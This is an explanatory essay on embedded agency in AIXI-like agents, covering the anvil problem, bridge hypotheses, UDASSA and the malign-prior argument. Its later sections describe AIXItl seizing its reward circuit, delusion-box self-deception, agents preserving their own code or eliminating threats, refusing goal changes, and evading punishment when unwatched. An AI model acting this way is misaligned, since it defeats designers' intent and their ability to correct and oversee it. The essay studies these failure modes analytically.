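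Wyeth's proposal depends on what AIXI does after taking an action it would not have chosen. If AIXI accepts the action as its own and carries on, it behaves like a player who has taken over the controller from a clumsy friend and learns nothing about the game from the friend's mistakes. Wyeth's version instead ignores its record of past actions and works out from its percepts what it should have chosen at each step. If it can also see what its body did, it can notice when its movements differ from its choices.

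Wyeth proves that this agent handles computable tampering as well as possible. When its actions are tampered with, the agent receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as an untouched AIXI in an otherwise identical environment that has the tampering built in. Engineers could therefore interfere with the agent's hardware in small, harmless ways and let it learn that physical changes to a certain box spoil its actions. By ordinary extrapolation, it should then expect an anvil dropped on the box to spoil them permanently.

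This seems to be the best formal answer to the anvil problem within AIXI's framework. Wyeth doesn't claim that it solves every problem of embedded agents. The theorem assumes that the agent can work out exactly what AIXI would have chosen, but a real machine can only approximate this. A machine that gained computing power might mistake its own earlier errors for tampering and conclude that more computing power prevents tampering. It would then seek upgrades, but Wyeth has not been able to prove that this happens. The agent also learns about its physical nature only when something interferes with its performance, and perhaps could not infer it from the existence of computers alone.

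Wyeth and Hutter examined a more direct approach in the embeddedness paper. Their joint AIXI predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence, so the same programs must explain both. They tested it on an environment that returns each action bit as the reward. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of even this rule. An adversary would have to pick those actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself.

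Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic environments. But it also removes the missing probability, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the agent's chance of death.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It allows environments to consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. This puts the agent within the class of things it can reason about. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

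### Why Cai protects its sensor

The Cai with parts has a bridge hypothesis that links its colours to the middle-left tile of its body, where its sensor sits. This hypothesis already implies that the colours will stop if an anvil crushes that tile, so Cai doesn't need an extra clause about death. The rival view, that the colours come from the tile until it breaks and then continue without it, takes more bits to state. AIXI, by contrast, needs extra bits to state that its percepts will end.

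Cai doesn't need to value its own survival either, since a working sensor helps it make grey tiles. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it plans 100 pushes and picks the right tile 90% of the time with the sensor but only half the time without it. The sensor then adds 40 grey tiles, so Cai should protect it whenever doing so means losing fewer than 40. For the same reason, Cai should protect the part of its brain that stores its goal. It refuses a pill that would make it want white tiles, because it can predict that taking the pill would lead to fewer grey ones.

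Bensinger notes that Cai doesn't need a complete model of itself for this, and that the programmers don't have to foresee every accident. He thinks a Cartesian agent can deal with such dangers only if somebody has taught it in advance to avoid the percepts that tend to come before them. But he has no program that reasons as Cai does, and he lists even the theory of how bridge hypotheses should work as an open problem. Xia seems right to complain that "let's be more naturalistic" is a slogan rather than an algorithm.

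### Training AIXI to be careful

Xia's more practical suggestion is to leave AIXI's beliefs alone and train its behaviour, lowering its reward a little when it starts to lift an anvil and raising the reward as it backs away from a volcano. Solomonoff induction generalises extremely well, so after training with several dangerous objects, AIXI should recognise the next one without help.

Rob objects that the training teaches AIXI to predict what the programmers consider dangerous, so it has no reason to avoid a threat they would miss. It also teaches AIXI to expect small, passing punishments, which might be worth enduring if AIXI suspects that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff. Xia suggests letting the punishments grow until AIXI expects an enormous one. Rob replies that the expected punishment might have to be as large as all of AIXI's future reward, and that avoiding it could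 dominate everything AIXI did. AIXI may also notice that a hand moves towards a button before each punishment. It could then go to the cliff when nobody was watching and discover that the punishments had stopped.

The specialist who mentioned the crossed arms is more hopeful. Adults teach children about danger in much the same way, with warnings and sometimes deception, and AIXI might be easier to teach than a teenager because it explores only when it has rational grounds to. With care, it could settle on a view of the world that fits everything it has seen, even if that view is wrong about actions it never tries. The specialist also proposes a pessimistic version of AIXI, which might be easy to control but would need some prompting before it acted. Both proposals could prevent accidents, though an agent with false beliefs about untried actions is safe only while it has no reason to try them.

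According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil. Most people in history believed in a soul separate from the body, and they mostly managed fine. Hutter also expects AIXI to form a model of its body by watching itself act, much as people see their own hands when they write. However, that model might leave out the hardware that produces and stores its actions, which is the part the anvil would hit.

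Commenters objected that pain protects people, whatever they believe about souls. People who can't feel pain do injure themselves, sometimes fatally. Some jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on damaged feet until they lose a leg to infection. Wyeth responds by proposing to give AIXI pain too. Sensors in its body could lower its reward whenever something threatened to damage it. Nobody would have to explain to AIXI what its body was, because it could learn to avoid whatever set off these signals long before it understood them.

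Automatic pain resolves Rob's worry about the hand and the button, provided AIXI can't tamper with the sensors. But a sensor detects only the kinds of damage it was built to detect, so one that detects dents would miss a magnet wiping a memory chip. AIXI also can't learn about a fatal injury from pain that stops after each injury.

Another defence is that every learner faces this problem. V_V, a commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, pointed out that researchers already know how hard it is to learn in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Early papers on AIXI avoided the difficulty by assuming that the agent could always recover. V_V doubted that any general solution exists beyond supervision or prior knowledge of the particular environment. The anonymous specialist agreed that any learner, human or not, might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this was a bad idea. A parent in the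 comments added that their children would have made such mistakes without constant supervision.

This is right about an agent that has only its own experience to learn from. But people can learn that anvils are deadly without dying. Rob can see another person die or suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about himself, because he regards himself as one mind among many. AIXI can predict other people's brains, but none of its hypotheses describe it as one of them. A bridge hypothesis lets an agent learn from other agents' fatal mistakes, though it can't protect the agent from dangers nobody has encountered.

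V_V also suggested that AIXI could do without the concept of death. Instead of "this destroys me", AIXI can consider "this leaves the world in a state where I can never again earn much reward". Bensinger accepted this but replied that an agent needs to know much more about its hardware than when it will die.

Another commenter described a version of AIXI that could learn the lesson directly. It runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. When an accident destroys one machine, the agent can no longer see or act there. The commenter asked why, after a few such losses, the agent would behave irrationally about losing them all.

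The commenter seems to have a good case about total destruction. Each loss shows the agent a stream of percepts stopping, so the end of all of them is no longer unprecedented and becomes more like the zero at the end of Xia's countdown. If rewards arrive through the same machines, the agent should expect them to stop too, and protect what remains. But these losses teach the agent only about its cameras and motors. It could still expect to go on thinking after all its percepts stop, and it has learned nothing about damage that spoils its reasoning but leaves the cameras running. The commenter conceded that the agent might behave irrationally about other changes to itself, such as cutting its own communication cables.

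Xia's last argument in *The Problem with AIXI* is that AIXI doesn't have to understand any of this itself. Any agent that reasons as Cai does will presumably be computable, so AIXI already has it among its programs. If naturalized reasoning predicts better, AIXI will eventually give that program most of the weight and use its predictions. Rob replies that a program gains weight only by predicting percepts. For every program that correctly predicts the anvil's effect, there is a simpler one that fits the past equally well but predicts that percepts will continue after the crash. AIXI would have to know which one to trust before the anvil fell, when both had the same record.

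## Finding the observer inside a simulated universe

Xia's last argument assumes that AIXI already has the right program. The commenter who argued that AIXI finds its own bridge unaided described what that program might look like. Suppose a program can calculate the state of the universe, *S*(*t*), at every time *t*. The machine that runs AIXI is somewhere in that universe. AIXI can then predict its data with a function *f* that finds the machine in *S*(*t*) and returns the bits arriving at its input:

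$$\text{percept at time }t=f(S(t))$$

Here *f* is the bridge, and AIXI would come across it while searching for short programs that fit its data.

Programs of this form can be short because the laws of physics seem to be short. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. An uncompressed photograph takes up millions of bytes. Apart from random noise, which both programs would have to list, a program that lists the images in a few days of a robot's video is far longer than one that simulates the universe and reads the images off.

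### What the reading function must specify

The function has to specify a place, a time and a code. For the robot with the camera, the place is the part of memory where the camera's numbers arrive. The time includes the moment of the first percept and the rate at which others follow. The code turns physical states into data by specifying which charges count as 1 and in what order the bits combine to make 200.

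A robot that drives around has no fixed location. The function could list the robot's whole route, but each turn would add bits. It could instead give the robot's location at one moment and a rule for following the object there. The rule adds the same number of bits whatever route the robot takes.

The formula leaves out AIXI's actions, as the commenter admitted. A full program also needs an address for the place where each action enters the simulated universe, such as the wire to a motor.

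### The price of an address

Hutter uses one program, *q*, to generate the universe and a second, *s*, to read that universe and extract one observer's data. To avoid disputes about human observers, he uses a video camera as the observer. Among all pairs that reproduce the data so far, he chooses the one with the smallest total length, ℓ(*q*) + ℓ(*s*), so a bit in the bridge program *s* counts as much as a bit in *q*.

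The length of *s* has to count, or absurd theories win. For example, writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces a string that contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. A tiny program can print this string, but nobody can predict anything from it without knowing where in the string we are, and specifying that takes about as many bits as writing out the whole record. Hutter calls this a theory of nothing, and it fails for the same reason as the apricot example.

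Real addresses are much shorter. Hutter imagines sorting all the stars that have ever existed, roughly 3 × 10²² of them, by date of creation. The Sun's position in the list takes 75 bits. Another 3 bits pick out Earth among eight planets, and 33 pick out one person among seven billion. The total is 111 bits, while Hutter guesses that physics takes at least 16,000. His total leaves out the code needed to recognise a star or a person in the raw state of the universe, and that code could easily take more than 111 bits. Giving coordinates instead avoids the need for this code, and Hutter expects them to take more bits than his list but still very few.

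He counts bits in the same way to compare models of the planets. The Sun-centred model has simpler laws, but old astronomical tables record the sky as seen from Earth, so *s* has to convert the model's positions into the view from Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if it saved more bits in *q* than it added to *s*. Cai faces the same trade-off between hypotheses A and B.

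The number of bits needed to specify a location can affect the agent's beliefs even when the laws are the same. Suppose one simulated universe contains two machines that have received exactly the agent's data. Specifying the first machine's location takes 200 bits, and specifying the second's takes 190. The second location then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the first. If the two machines are about to receive different percepts, the agent expects the second machine's percept with a probability of about 99.9%. Together, 1,024 locations that each take 200 bits to specify would have the same weight as the second machine's location.

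As with Cai's hypotheses, the data don't support this preference, and a change of programming language could remove it. Addresses matter most when the differences between them are too large for a reasonable change of language to reverse.

### Weighing observers

This kind of weighting is the basis of UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), a theory about which observer one should expect to be. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list mailing list, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

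Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, explains the two halves. The universal distribution is Solomonoff's prior applied to any pattern of information, whose weight Finney calls its measure. The self-selection assumption, which Finney admits is vague, is that you are more likely to be a pattern with a high measure. He suspects that observers like us get most of their measure from programs in two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. For an observer-moment *x*, meaning an observer's experience at one moment, these programs contribute

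$$m(x)=\sum_{(U,f)\,:\,f(U)=x}2^{-\ell(U)-\ell(f)}$$

where *U* is the program for the universe and *f* is the program that reads the moment off.

Finney estimated that *f* could take less than 1,000 bits in a universe about the size of the visible one, including some 300 to locate a piece of space the size of a brain. He thought the experience itself would contain at least gigabytes of information. A program that stored the experience outright would therefore have far less measure than one that simulated a universe and found the experience there.

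The estimate fails if the universe keeps splitting into branches, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, because *f* must also specify a branch. Finney feared that this could take more bits than storing the experience. Hutter's accounting seems to handle the problem better. For a theory with random events, he adds |log₂ *P*| bits, where *P* is the probability that the theory gives to the observer's data. *P* sums the probabilities of all branches that look the same to the observer, so only chance events that affect the data add bits.

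UDASSA has the strange consequence that a large, slow brain has more measure than a small, fast one, because it is easier to find. Finney tentatively accepted this and remarked that moving your mind to a tiny, fast computer might therefore be like taking a large chance of dying. Similarly, a computer two atoms thick might count twice, since *f* could point at either layer. A commenter on Christiano's version replied that *f* could follow the computation instead of pointing at atoms. The length of *f* would then hardly change if the computer lost a layer.

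UDASSA also gives an agent less guidance about what to expect than Solomonoff induction does, because it weighs moments separately. Suppose somebody copies you and then copies the copy. As Dai pointed out, UDASSA gives each of the three resulting moments a measure, but it doesn't determine whether you should have expected to end up as the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3. Solomonoff induction requires one program to print the whole sequence of percepts, so its *f* has to keep following one observer.

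Dai later abandoned UDASSA for updateless decision theory. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, warned that an AI built on UDASSA could never accept that something uncomputable exists, whatever it observed. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, had already acknowledged one example, that the universal distribution gives probability zero to a device that could tell whether any given program will halt.

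### Beings who choose a cheap address

An address can also take few bits to specify because somebody chose it on purpose. The argument that Solomonoff's prior is malign relies on this possibility. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* traces the argument to a post by Christiano.

Some short programs simulate universes with simpler laws than ours. Intelligent beings may evolve in one of them and work out that agents elsewhere use Solomonoff's prior to make decisions. To influence such an agent, they find a place in their universe that has a short description and write there the data that the agent has received so far. The program "run this universe and read that place" now fits everything the agent has seen. When an important decision approaches, the beings continue the data with whatever will get the agent to do what they want.

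The beings have to guess the agent's data, so it isn't obvious why this program should beat the true one. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* attributes the advantage to an "anthropic update". The beings can use the fact that somebody is feeding the data to a Solomonoff inductor, whereas the inductor can't use that fact about itself. The true program has to pick out one sensor from everything in our universe, while the beings only have to consider sensors whose data influence decisions that matter to them.

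Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose, for illustration, that our laws take 1,000 bits and the agent's address takes 200, so the true program has 1,200. The beings' universe takes 50 bits and their chosen place in it takes 20. If they divide their efforts among possible universes in the same proportions as the prior, guessing our laws adds the same 1,000 bits. They then have to pick the agent out of only 2³⁰ important ones, which adds 30 bits instead of 200. Their program totals 1,100 bits, so it is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the true one. If their universe took 250 bits instead of 50, the true program would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as theirs.

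Such beliefs can lead the robot with the lamp to defeat its own goal. The robot wants a lit room, and its lamp is on. It gives probability 0.9 to being in a simulation that the beings run, and 0.1 to being in an ordinary room. The beings will keep the simulated room lit only if the robot presses its switch, which the robot knows because the program that simulates them also predicts what they will do. In the ordinary room, pressing the switch turns the lamp off. Pressing therefore gives a 0.9 probability of a lit room, and not pressing gives 0.1, so the robot presses the switch. If the room is ordinary after all, it goes dark. In that case, the robot may have described both universes correctly and been wrong only about which one its data come from.

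A reply under *Some problems with making induction benign* suggests that a good goal might protect the agent. If an agent on the real Earth can affect far more than its simulated copies can, it should act as though it were on Earth. If a lit ordinary room were worth 100 and a lit simulated one were worth 1, leaving the switch alone would have an expected value of 10, against 0.9 for pressing it. This doesn't help AIXI, which values only the rewards it receives. The reply also notes that if an agent learns its goal by watching a human teacher, beings who can distort its predictions about the teacher can distort the goal too.

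### Doubts about the malign prior

The argument depends on beings who understand the agent well enough to control it. Critics ask how beings inside a program could understand the prior when the prior contains them and every other program. According to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the argument requires a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control its user. One reply there is that such gaps are unsurprising, because algorithms for the same problem almost always differ greatly in efficiency. A gap is therefore plausible in general, but it would still have to be large enough for the beings to reproduce a particular agent's data without a mistake.

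Other sceptics doubt that intelligence is simple enough to appear in short programs. This objection is weaker, because the program only needs to contain laws under which an intelligent being eventually evolves, not a design for one, and Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalise programs for running a long time.

*Some problems with making induction benign* doubts that a speed prior, which does penalise running time, would solve the problem, because a program could reason abstractly about what the beings would write without simulating their universe. One reply questions how such a program could know what to print without simulating the beings.

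No physical machine can run Solomonoff induction, so the argument applies to real systems only if they resemble it in the relevant way. Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Induction*, questions whether the method is a good ideal for machine learning. *Some problems with making induction benign* extends the worry to very large neural networks that could simulate a universe, but considers networks probably safe if they don't reuse parameters in different places.

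An explicit bridge wouldn't remove the danger. Suppose the agent knows that it is a physical machine and asks which of the machines with its data it might be. Aliens could build many machines and feed them the same data, followed by a message of their choice. If most machines with those data belong to the aliens, the agent should expect the message. With enough galaxies, the aliens could do this without simulations, by building "zoos", real planets resembling Earth, and using nanobots to influence what people there say.

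A designer could give more weight to machines whose decisions affect more of the universe. But the designer would have to know in advance which parts of the universe matter, and aliens could exploit any error by giving their zoos control of a region that the designer wrongly counted as important.

A more direct remedy is to shorten the true address. One reply suggests letting the agent refer to its own source code in only a few bits, so that "find the place where this code is running" becomes a short address. It also suggests supplying models of physics or bridge rules that the agent can use without a large penalty. In the example with 1,200 bits, cutting the agent's address from 200 bits to 50 would shorten the true program to 1,050 bits, compared with the beings' 1,100. The beings could respond by running the code themselves, but the true program would still keep a substantial share of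 the weight. Defenders of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a formal theory of physical agents, claim that their agents escape malign simulations altogether.

### Consciousness and the length of a bridge

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a November 2025 LessWrong post about Solomonoff induction (SI), applies the complexity penalty on a reading function to a dispute about consciousness. The post reconstructs an argument from a talk by cube_flipper. Computationalists hold that a brain's experiences depend only on the computations it carries out, so a perfect simulation of it on a digital computer would have the same experiences. Physicalists, in the post's sense, identify experience with some fairly simple physical phenomenon in the brain, such as activity in its electromagnetic field.

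In this argument, a model of the world has three parts: a complete physics, a "phenomenal bridge" that gives the experience at any region of space and time, and a pointer to one's own region. This splits *f* into a general rule (the bridge) and one's own location (the pointer). If our beliefs should match the results of Solomonoff induction, we should prefer the shorter of two bridges that fit our experience equally well. According to the argument, physicalist bridges are shorter and fit at least as well. If a theory of consciousness is just a theory of this bridge, and the same bridge applies to everyone, we should be physicalists about consciousness.

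The main disagreement is over description length. A physicalist bridge only has to pick out a pattern in a field. A computationalist bridge has to pick out something similar and then interpret it, which may mean recognising electrical parts as logic gates, the gates as machine code, and the code as a program in some higher language. Computationalists say the number of layers makes no difference to experience, but each layer makes the description longer.

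The post rejects the claim that computationalist bridges are longer, but acknowledges that it has no specific alternative. A short, general definition of when a physical system carries out a computation would cover all the layers at once, but finding one is an unsolved problem. A simple definition might also be uncomputable, which would make it infinitely long by Solomonoff's standard. The post credits Mahmoud Ghanem with the remark that, without such a definition, we shouldn't believe computationalism even about computers.

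A reply considers a future in which a person keeps moving between different kinds of hardware while the same computation continues. Suppose, using invented figures, that a physicalist bridge needs 100 bits for each kind of hardware and a computationalist bridge needs 300 bits in total. The physicalist bridge is 2²⁰⁰ times as probable at first. If the experience stays the same on four kinds of hardware, the physicalist bridge needs 400 bits, and the computationalist bridge is then 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable.

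The physicalist can answer that the experience would change, or that a person who reports no change has a false memory. So the saving supports computationalism only if the experience stays the same, which is the point in dispute. Another reply is that experience follows necessarily from physical law, so the bridge should add no complexity. This seems inadequate for a predictor, which still needs some procedure for getting from the physical state to its data.

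The dispute is easier to settle for an artificial agent's percepts. If the agent updates on the number 200 after a change of chip, that can't be explained away as a false memory of receiving 200. The agent can compare each bridge hypothesis's prediction with the percept that arrived. This comparison doesn't settle whether the agent is conscious, which the agent doesn't need to know to use its camera.

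### Replacing the robot's parts

Hardware changes are also a good test of the commenter's defence of AIXI. Suppose the robot's lamp stays on and its camera keeps delivering 200. The function *f* could take the number from any of several points between the lamp and the robot's reasoning, and every version would fit the data as long as the hardware stayed the same. The table shows what each version predicts when something changes.

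| Where *f* reads | Lens covered | Camera replaced | Memory board replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp | still 200 | still 200 | still 200 |
| The old camera's sensor | a low number | readings from the old camera, now in a drawer | still 200 |
| The old memory board | a low number | the new camera's readings | whatever is on the old board, now in a drawer |
| Whatever feeds the robot's updating | a low number | the new camera's readings | readings that reach the new board |

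Covering the lens rules out the first version, and replacing the camera normally rules out the second. AIXI can learn from both events. It doesn't need to be told that it has a camera, because the physics in *S*(*t*) models everything that happens before the point where *f* reads.

The last two versions make the same predictions until somebody replaces the memory board. The fourth probably takes more bits, because it has to define "the robot's updating" in terms of charges and atoms, the same unsolved problem that computationalism faces. If the difference is 40 bits, AIXI considers the third version about a trillion times as probable and expects its next percepts to come from the old board, which is now in a drawer. When readings arrive from the new board, AIXI drops the third version.

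An agent with an explicit bridge hypothesis would make the same mistake if it used the same prior. So the commenter is right that an implicit *f* can serve much of the same purpose as an explicit bridge. Writing the bridge separately doesn't improve any prediction by itself, but it lets a designer adjust the prior. If hypotheses could refer to the robot's own source code in a few bits, the fourth version would be short, and the robot could predict the effect of a new board before anyone installed it. A designer could achieve something similar in Solomonoff induction by choosing a universal machine with a short name for that code. This works only for computable agents such as AIXItl, because AIXI is uncomputable and has no source code to name.

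The defence works less well for damage to the hardware that chooses actions, such as the magnet that wipes AIXI's memory. No choice of *f* makes AIXI account for such damage when it plans, because *f* only reads data out of the simulation, while AIXI's actions enter it from outside. The agent would also need an outgoing bridge, under which each motor command depends on the state of the robot's processor.

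An implicit *f* also makes it unclear what the robot's goal refers to. As the 2025 post concedes, Solomonoff induction might mix physics and bridge in whatever way saves the most bits, so there may be no identifiable *S*(*t*) in which to look for the lamp. This matters when somebody offers the robot a better camera. Suppose AIXI runs the robot, receives a reward for each high reading, and believes that its readings will still come from the old camera's sensor after the swap. It expects darkness in the drawer where the old camera will go, and no further reward, so it refuses. A robot with the same mistaken bridge but a goal about the lamp also expects to see only the drawer, but it expects the lamp to stay on. It therefore has a reason to refuse only if it will need to see the lamp to keep it lit.

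## AIXItl's reward circuit and the delusion box

An agent that is right about where its rewards come from can be a bigger problem for its designers than one that is wrong about where its readings will come from, like the robot that refused a better camera. Bensinger makes this point with AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI.

AIXItl is computable in principle but not in practice. It considers programs of up to *l* bits and allows each one time *t* per cycle, so a cycle takes roughly *t*·2^*l*. If *l* is 1,000, that is over 10³⁰⁰ times *t*. AIXItl itself is longer than *l* bits, so none of its hypotheses can contain a complete copy of it. But a hypothesis can describe smaller parts of its machine, and the part that registers reward may be quite small.

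### Finding the circuit

Suppose AIXItl controls a robot whose only camera points outwards. The designers press a button when they like what the robot has done. A wire carries the signal to a circuit in the robot's computer, and the voltage there sets the reward that AIXItl receives.

At first AIXItl knows none of this. Then it notices a shadow that moves whenever it moves, and later it sees a camera reflected in a mirror. It can learn the shape of its casing by ramming a wall and looking at the dent, or it may find its own plans in a filing cabinet. Given time, it can build instruments that turn heat or voltage into visible patterns, and use them to study the computer behind the camera.

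By now AIXItl has three explanations for its past rewards, which may depend on good work, on the button or on the voltage in the circuit. When everything works normally, the three always occur together, so AIXItl can't tell from its data which explanation is right. Then it touches the circuit with a probe. The voltage rises and a reward arrives even though nobody is near the button and AIXItl has done no work, a result that only the voltage hypothesis predicted.

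AIXItl can now compare two plans. Suppose 1,000 cycles remain and useful work earns a reward of 1 in 60% of them, for an expected total of 600. Opening the casing and fixing the voltage at its maximum takes 20 cycles without reward, but every later cycle gives a reward of 1. This second plan totals 980 if nobody interferes, so AIXItl chooses it.

The designers relied on their own bridge hypothesis, which linked reward to good work and held only while they controlled the circuit. AIXItl's bridge hypothesis is more accurate, and this hurts the designers, because AIXItl would have kept working if it had gone on believing that reward depended on the work itself.

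Seizing the circuit is consistent with AIXItl's own standards, since it gets AIXItl the reward it is designed to maximize, whereas the anvil was a mistake by AIXI's standards because it deprived AIXI of rewards it could have had. More data and better reasoning therefore won't correct AIXItl's behavior. They will probably make it worse, since whatever AIXItl learns about its hardware may show it another way to reach the circuit.

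### Preference solipsism and wireheading

Bensinger calls an agent like this a preference solipsist, meaning that its final goals concern only its own states. AIXItl may know a great deal about the world, but it uses this knowledge only to predict which percepts will follow its actions. The states needn't be percepts, since an agent could also have preferences about its own work tape or actions, as Bensinger points out in a comment on *Bridge Collapse*.

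Wireheading means getting a high score by taking control of the signal or sensor instead of bringing about what it was meant to measure. An agent can be a preference solipsist without wireheading, because preference solipsism concerns only what the agent wants. If it can't reach its reward circuit, it may do the intended work for as long as it runs.

The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment published by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which electrically stimulating rats' brains strongly reinforced whatever the rats had been doing. The novelist Larry Niven later used the word for fictional brain stimulation that works like a severe drug addiction. Yudkowsky applied it to machines that seize their reward channels, but he now considers it misleading.

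According to Bensinger, Niven's wireheads lack self-control. They still have complicated goals but lose sight of them in pursuit of short-term pleasure, whereas AIXItl has no goal other than reward. Bensinger suggests "pleasure addiction" or "pathological hedonism" for the human case and reserves "preference solipsism" for agents like AIXItl. Many addicts would like to be rid of their addiction, but AIXItl would resist any treatment that gave its reward circuit back to the designers, because it would expect less reward afterwards.

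### The delusion box

According to the wiki page *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, whatever its users were trying to teach it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau formalized a similar idea and asked whether it also applies to agents that don't seek reward.

They divide the world into an inner environment and a device that they call the delusion box. At each step *t*, the inner environment produces an observation, written *o*ₜᵉ, which passes through the box on its way to the agent. The agent's action has two parts. One goes to the inner environment as usual, and the other is a program *d*ₜ for the box to run. The agent then receives

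$$o_t=d_t(o_t^{e})$$

The box's program initially leaves every observation unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, including one that shows a lit lamp whatever the camera records. In effect, the agent can rewrite the bridge between its percepts and the inner environment.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents, all of which choose the action with the highest expected value. The value of a history *h* of actions and observations is

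$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a\sum_o\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

where ρ is the agent's prior over environments, *u*(*h*) is the score it gives to the history, and *w* determines how much a score counts at each future step. The agents differ only in *u* and *w*.

| Agent | Score after history *h* | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, from 0 to 1 | all steps up to a fixed horizon, equally | yes |
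| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations first satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | each step half as much as the one before | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | all steps up to a fixed horizon, equally | yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total prior weight of the environments that fit *h* | one step, a fixed distance ahead | not constantly |

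The reward-seeking agent makes the box print a reward of 1 forever. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be its probability that there is a box, and *r* the average reward per step that it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), because no environment pays more than 1. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

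$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest behaviour earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is a probability of 2/3, and it rises to about 0.91 if honest behaviour earns 0.9. Designers can delay the tampering by rewarding honest behaviour generously, but the agent loses its motive to tamper only if honest behaviour always earns the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent's goal depends only on its observations, although the agent looks safer because a goal such as "reach the lamp at the end of the corridor" seems to concern the world. To this agent, reaching the lamp means receiving the observations it would receive there. Suppose the walk takes 11 steps, while the box could display the right view in one. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent uses the box once it assigns a probability above 2¹⁻¹¹, or 1 in 1,024, to the box's existence.

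The prediction-seeking agent's goal is to predict its observations correctly, so it prefers easily predicted observations to learning how a complex environment works. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the environments it still considers possible. Suppose, for illustration, that its environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and that all the environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. The agent may then make about 1,000 mistakes before it predicts its environment well, but it needs only about 40 to become convinced that it has a delusion box. It then has the box output only zeros, which it predicts perfectly.

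The knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions to rule out as many environments as it can. Suppose eight equally probable environments remain, all with a box. Four predict a corridor behind a door, and the other four predict a cupboard. If the agent opens the door with the box switched off, it eliminates half of the environments. If it has the box print zeros, it learns nothing, because all eight predict zeros. Using the box constantly would therefore prevent it from telling environments with a box apart. Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent won't use the box all the time. An agent that is unsure whether it has a box might well try it once, since the result would eliminate some environments.

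The knowledge-seeking agent is arguably a preference solipsist too, since its final goal concerns only its own knowledge. So a goal about one's own states doesn't always lead to self-deception. Whether it does depends on whether the agent can reach the desired state without input from the outside world, and the delusion box can't supply information about anything outside itself.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems premature, because the agent would study a lamp but have no reason to keep it lit for anyone, and it might learn more by taking the lamp apart. Its measure of knowledge is also odd. The agent considers only deterministic environments, so each unpredictable coin toss rules out environments with about half of the remaining weight, and the agent might count a long series of tosses as a large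 gain in knowledge.

The arguments about the other three agents are more persuasive, though Ring and Orseau present most of them informally, without proofs. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to consider it plausible that a box exists.

The three agents that use the box lose touch with the world to different degrees. The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe its surroundings accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations, so they can no longer see what is around them. Ring and Orseau think this loss of sight is closer to human drug use.

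How the reward-seeking agent uses its clear view matters once the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to print zero. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step until the environment changes its code, after which the rewards stop. The best reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

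A goal-seeking agent in the same position might look for a safe place before switching on the box. It might hide, negotiate with whatever threatens it, or eliminate the threat.

### The number on the screen

The delusion box is a device that the agent already controls. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne ask how an agent would come to care about its sensor when its designers meant it to care about what the sensor measures. An article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, presents their main example for general readers.

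A magic box has a screen showing a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. The number is always correct, so the designers don't have to worry about describing their wishes badly. A camera films the screen, and the agent receives the number in the camera's image as its reward.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. Cohen calls them the distal model, in which reward equals the number on the screen, and the proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera captures. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper marked "1" between the camera and the screen. If the screen shows 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the distal model is false. The agent's program has recorded that reward even if the designers object that the paper doesn't count.

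The test is worth making even if the agent strongly favours the distal model. Suppose it gives the proximal model a probability of only 0.1, good behaviour keeps the screen at 0.6, and there are 1,001 steps left. The test uses one step, so the agent loses at most 0.6. If the proximal model is true, the agent can leave the paper in place and gain an extra 0.4 on each of the remaining 1,000 steps, or 400 in total. The expected gain is 40, so the agent makes the test. It wouldn't make the test if there were five steps left and the probability were one in a billion.

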